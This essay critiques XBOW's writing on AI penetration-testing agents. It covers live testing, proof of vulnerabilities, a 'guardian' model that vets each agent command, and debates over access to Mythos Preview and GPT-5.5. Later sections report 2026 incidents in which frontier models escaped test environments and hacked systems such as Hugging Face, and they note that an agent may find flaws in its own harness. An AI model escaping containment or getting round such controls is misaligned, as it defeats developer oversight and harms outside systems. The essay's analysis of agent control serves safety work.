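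Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an expensive annual test finds any flaw 90% of the time, and a cheap weekly test finds it half the time. A new flaw would survive for about 32 weeks on average under the annual test, and for a week and a half under the weekly one. This assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the flaw and that someone promptly fixes it. Ziegler's own statistics are a weaker argument, because the catalogue mostly lists flaws in software that companies buy or download. If attackers use such a flaw before it is public, frequent testing helps only if the company's agents discover it too.

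Each test also has to be broad. In *AI for Pentesting*, Ziegler compares an attack to the point of a sword and defense to a shield that has to "cover it all". To get that coverage, XBOW uses many short-lived agents, and coordinating agents track what the others have covered.

### Why he wants a running target

Some flaws aren't in the source code. An online shop might have sound code but go live with a debugging page switched on, and only someone who looks at the running shop will see it. Other flaws come from combining safe parts unsafely. A program that converts images may be safe while it handles only the shop's own pictures, but become dangerous once the shop connects it to a public upload form. A careful reader could still spot that unsafe combination in the code, so the debugging page is the better argument for live testing.

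In his Mythos Preview review, Ziegler cites security expert Gary McGraw's remark that most defects can't be found by "staring at code". The fuller quote in SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* is about design defects, which McGraw says require "a higher-level understanding". Attacking a running site doesn't automatically provide that understanding either.

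The same review contains better evidence. In one of its tests, Mythos Preview did worse without the live site than without the source code, even though the code contained every flaw. It did best with both, when it could find a possible weakness in the code, probe the site to see how the weakness appeared there, and then write an exploit.

The test understates the value of live access in one respect, because the benchmark has none of the configuration flaws that only a running site reveals. It also overstates that value, because an agent without the live site has to write its exploit blind and can fail even after finding the right flaw. Part of the drop without live access therefore reflects the difficulty of proving a flaw, and a developer who can fix a suspicious line in five minutes may not need the proof. Ziegler gives no figures for this comparison in the text, so the size of the effect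 is unclear.

### Proving a flaw

Proof matters more to a company with thousands of suspected flaws and few people to fix them. In XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, Ziegler argues that a vulnerability exists only if someone can exercise it against a real system, and that anything else is a hypothesis. His example is Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronizes email with phones. An agent found odd behavior at login that suggested SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor run their own commands on a site's database. XBOW's software then sent requests that would delay the response if the flaw was real, and compared the response times with those of harmless requests. It reported the flaw only after the delays proved consistent.

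Ziegler overstates his case when he says a smarter model wouldn't help because language models don't observe reality. An agent that sends a request and reads the reply does observe something, and by his own later account, Mythos Preview rejected false alarms better than many earlier models. His case for a separate check is stronger, because an agent told to find a flaw is a poor judge of whether it has found one. XBOW's co-founder Brendan Dolan-Gavitt agrees. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him warning an audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

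XBOW also checks intermediate steps. In the online shop where changing a number in the web address reveals a stranger's order, the first task might be to find the order page, the second to find an order number that opens, and the third to find an order that doesn't open after logging out. The system verifies each answer before setting the next task, so an early mistake is less likely to ruin the later steps.

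In March, Ziegler wrote that this approach gives "zero false positives". The previous summer, in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor had put the false positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. De Moor also said that XBOW validated every bug it sent to HackerOne, so the two may have counted at different stages, or XBOW may have improved since.

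Requiring strict proof also means that the system discards real flaws it can't confirm. Suppose a shop accepts the same discount code twice. A timing check can't show whether that is a flaw, because the answer depends on what the owner intended. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that such loopholes are very hard for an AI to find, since it has to understand the business. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws AI tools find are relatively easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Both spoke in 2025, and models have improved a lot since, but an automated test that finds no flaws is still weak evidence that a shop's business rules are sound.

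### A body for the brain

Ziegler uses the phrase "a brain without a body" when comparing code audits with live attacks. He says an audit is mostly thinking, while an attack on a live site needs a body "whose skill and control can match the brain's power". The harness provides that skill through its tools, coordination and validation.

*XBOW Analysis*, from a small rival project called pwnkit, recommends a simple harness with three tools and a 25-line prompt. It concludes that the main limit is the model rather than the framework. But the same page lists a formatting error in pwnkit's own harness that had crashed the agent after its third turn on every challenge. A simple harness may be enough to find many flaws if it works correctly, but Ziegler wants the harness to do more than find flaws.

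XBOW also has to control its own agents, because an agent testing a customer's online shop could delete orders or crash the site while trying to do its job. Ziegler sorts the company's precautions into motive, method and opportunity. XBOW words each goal so that a harmful action doesn't count as a solution, gives each agent only the tools its task requires, and checks every action just before it runs. It also restricts at the network level which systems an agent can reach. Ziegler argues that these controls have to be automatic because a person would notice the trouble too late to stop the agent.

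Ziegler and his colleague Maria Knorps, a research engineer, describe the check before each action in the post *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*. A separate "guardian" compares each proposed command with XBOW's safety policies, using both fixed rules and a model. If the guardian blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and makes a new plan. An agent that keeps trying the same approach gets shut down. Ziegler and Knorps argue that the attacking model shouldn't be the only check on its own actions, because its job is to overcome obstacles.

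Grok 4.5 was blocked at least as often as several other models, but XBOW almost never had to shut a Grok agent down. Some other models proposed fewer forbidden actions but persisted more when blocked. Ziegler and Knorps see Grok's boldness as useful in a hacker as long as something outside the model restrains it, and they admit that some of the blocked commands would probably have caused problems. They give no counts, and their two measures, blocks and shutdowns, miss harmful commands that the guardian wrongly allows, which are the most worrying case.

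### The command-safety test

XBOW has a separate benchmark for that kind of mistake. Its staff labeled a large set of borderline scripts as safe or unsafe to run against a customer's site, then asked models to do the same. In the Mythos Preview review, Ziegler reports that Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, agreed with the labels 90.1% of the time. Opus 4.6 agreed 81.2% of the time and Mythos Preview only 77.8%, which he says "slightly shocked" the team.

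Haiku had an unfair advantage because XBOW had tuned the prompts for it, so Ziegler prefers to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. Those two differ by 3.4 percentage points. That difference could easily be chance with 500 cases but would be hard to dismiss with several thousand, and Ziegler says only that the set is large.

His account of the mistakes is more informative than the scores. Mythos Preview's mistakes were often defensible, he writes, because it applied the rules literally and some scripts broke only their spirit. Opus 4.6 judged scripts by the spirit of the rules. For example, a rule against deleting data doesn't literally cover a script that overwrites every order with blanks, though the difference would hardly matter to the shop's owner.

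Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws but no better at recognizing harm. It is less clear whether its hacking skill made its judgment worse, because better prompts might have closed the gap in judgment, and the test measures agreement with XBOW's staff on borderline cases, where reasonable people can differ. The result is still encouraging for a company choosing a guardian, since a cheap model with carefully written instructions may do the job better than the model that is best at hacking.

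### The sales pitch and the HackerOne ranking

Ziegler's argument favors XBOW's product, as he acknowledges when he calls the value of live access "the XBOW value proposition". SecurityWeek described the Mythos Preview evaluation as "independent benchmarking", which is fair in that XBOW didn't build the model, but XBOW does sell the live testing that proved so valuable in the evaluation. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and a company could act on it with a competitor's product or its own harness. A bigger problem is that Ziegler shows AI agents find flaws, but none of these posts compares break-ins at companies that test continuously with break-ins at similar companies that don't.

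XBOW's best-known public evidence is its first place on HackerOne, which critics say rests on minor flaws. In 2025 CyberScoop gave XBOW's score as about 17, apparently on HackerOne's impact scale of 1 to 50, and Prins said this reflected a focus on flaws of low to medium severity. He said tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, whose author is building a competing company, adds that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 on the platform since February 2024 and that most of the programs it reported to paid nothing. It also cites a calculation by a friend of the author that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

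People at XBOW have responded to some of this criticism. In summarity's June 2025 Hacker News thread, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that there was a lot of cross-site scripting, which he said was because it is so common, but said that all the reported flaws were real and many were critical. De Moor also rejected the criticism and promised examples of more complex bugs. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) wrote that the leaderboard "was never the goal in itself" and that XBOW would now focus on testing customers' software before release. He said the product was meant to help human testers, not replace them.

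The criticism weakens XBOW's publicity more than Ziegler's advice. A shop owner is glad to hear about a hundred real flaws of medium severity, even if they wouldn't impress a human expert. But in March 2026 Ziegler still cited the ranking as proof of ability "at the highest level" and wrote that there was "no human in the loop". That is true of finding and exploiting the flaws, although people chose the system's targets and reviewed its reports before XBOW sent them, as de Moor had explained to CyberScoop and as Ziegler partly acknowledges later in the same post.

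### Who should have the best models

XBOW's limits protect its customers from its own agents, but a criminal can build a harness without those limits. Ziegler's reviews pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because a chart of which model finds the most flaws per dollar is as useful to a criminal as to a customer.

In XBOW's post on affordable models, Ziegler argued that the danger would be "relatively contained" if only the best models could hack, and that cheap models broaden it. But even the danger from the best models is contained only if their developers can control them. In several incidents in 2026, frontier models escaped the closed environments where developers were testing them and hacked into other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). According to CyberScoop, Ziegler said that these incidents should alarm lawmakers, though the article doesn't mention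 a specific law he wants. The incidents should also worry anyone who relies on a harness for safety, because a harness is software, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in it.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give the makers of critical software time to fix flaws before other models caught up. By May about 40 organizations had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, and some were sharing what they learned in a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely with stricter safeguards and offered a less restricted version to defenders who passed its checks. Even those defenders couldn't use it to write malware or steal passwords.

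Two of Ziegler's colleagues prefer OpenAI's approach. In *GPT-5.5: Democratizing Cyber Capabilities*, Waisman and de Moor (2026) call Anthropic's arrangement a "private club" and compare it with vendor-sec, an invitation-only mailing list on which software makers shared news of unfixed flaws around 2000. They write that the flaws leaked anyway and outsiders were left unprotected. They worry about regional hospitals and small businesses, which need good tools but are never invited. They want broad access with identity checks and records of use, much like gun licensing.

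The comparison with vendor-sec is imperfect, because a leaked email gives attackers a flaw they can use the same day, while building a rival to Mythos Preview takes a lot of money and skill. XBOW's description of OpenAI's checks is also confusing, since it has GPT-5.5 open to everyone in ChatGPT but also has every user as a registered company. XBOW had something to gain too, as it announced in the same post that its customers will be able to use GPT-5.5. But it was already testing Mythos Preview, so it was criticizing restricted access that it had itself been given.

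They were right that the head start would be short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and by early May Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' advantage was disappearing faster than expected. The advantage probably lasted somewhat longer than the release dates suggest, because attackers would first have to get around the safeguards in the public version of GPT-5.5. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who is outside XBOW, made a similar complaint, writing that the Hugging Face break-in was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

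Dolan-Gavitt is more sympathetic to Anthropic. In an interview summarized in XBOW's *Why Claude Mythos Changes Cybersecurity Forever*, he argues that limiting access for a while may help defenders, although similar tools will spread quickly and organizations can't fix every vulnerable system before they do. This seems the most sensible of the three positions. Even a few weeks are valuable if the makers of widely used software spend them fixing flaws, because each fix can protect millions of people who never use the model. The delay helps much less for a hospital whose own website is badly configured.

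Ziegler hasn't taken a side in these writings. His review of GPT-5.5 appeared on the same day as his colleagues' post, but in it he notes only that a select few had seen Mythos while OpenAI was releasing its model freely. His argument about cheap models implies that invitations and identity checks can do little about a model anyone can download, though he doesn't say so.
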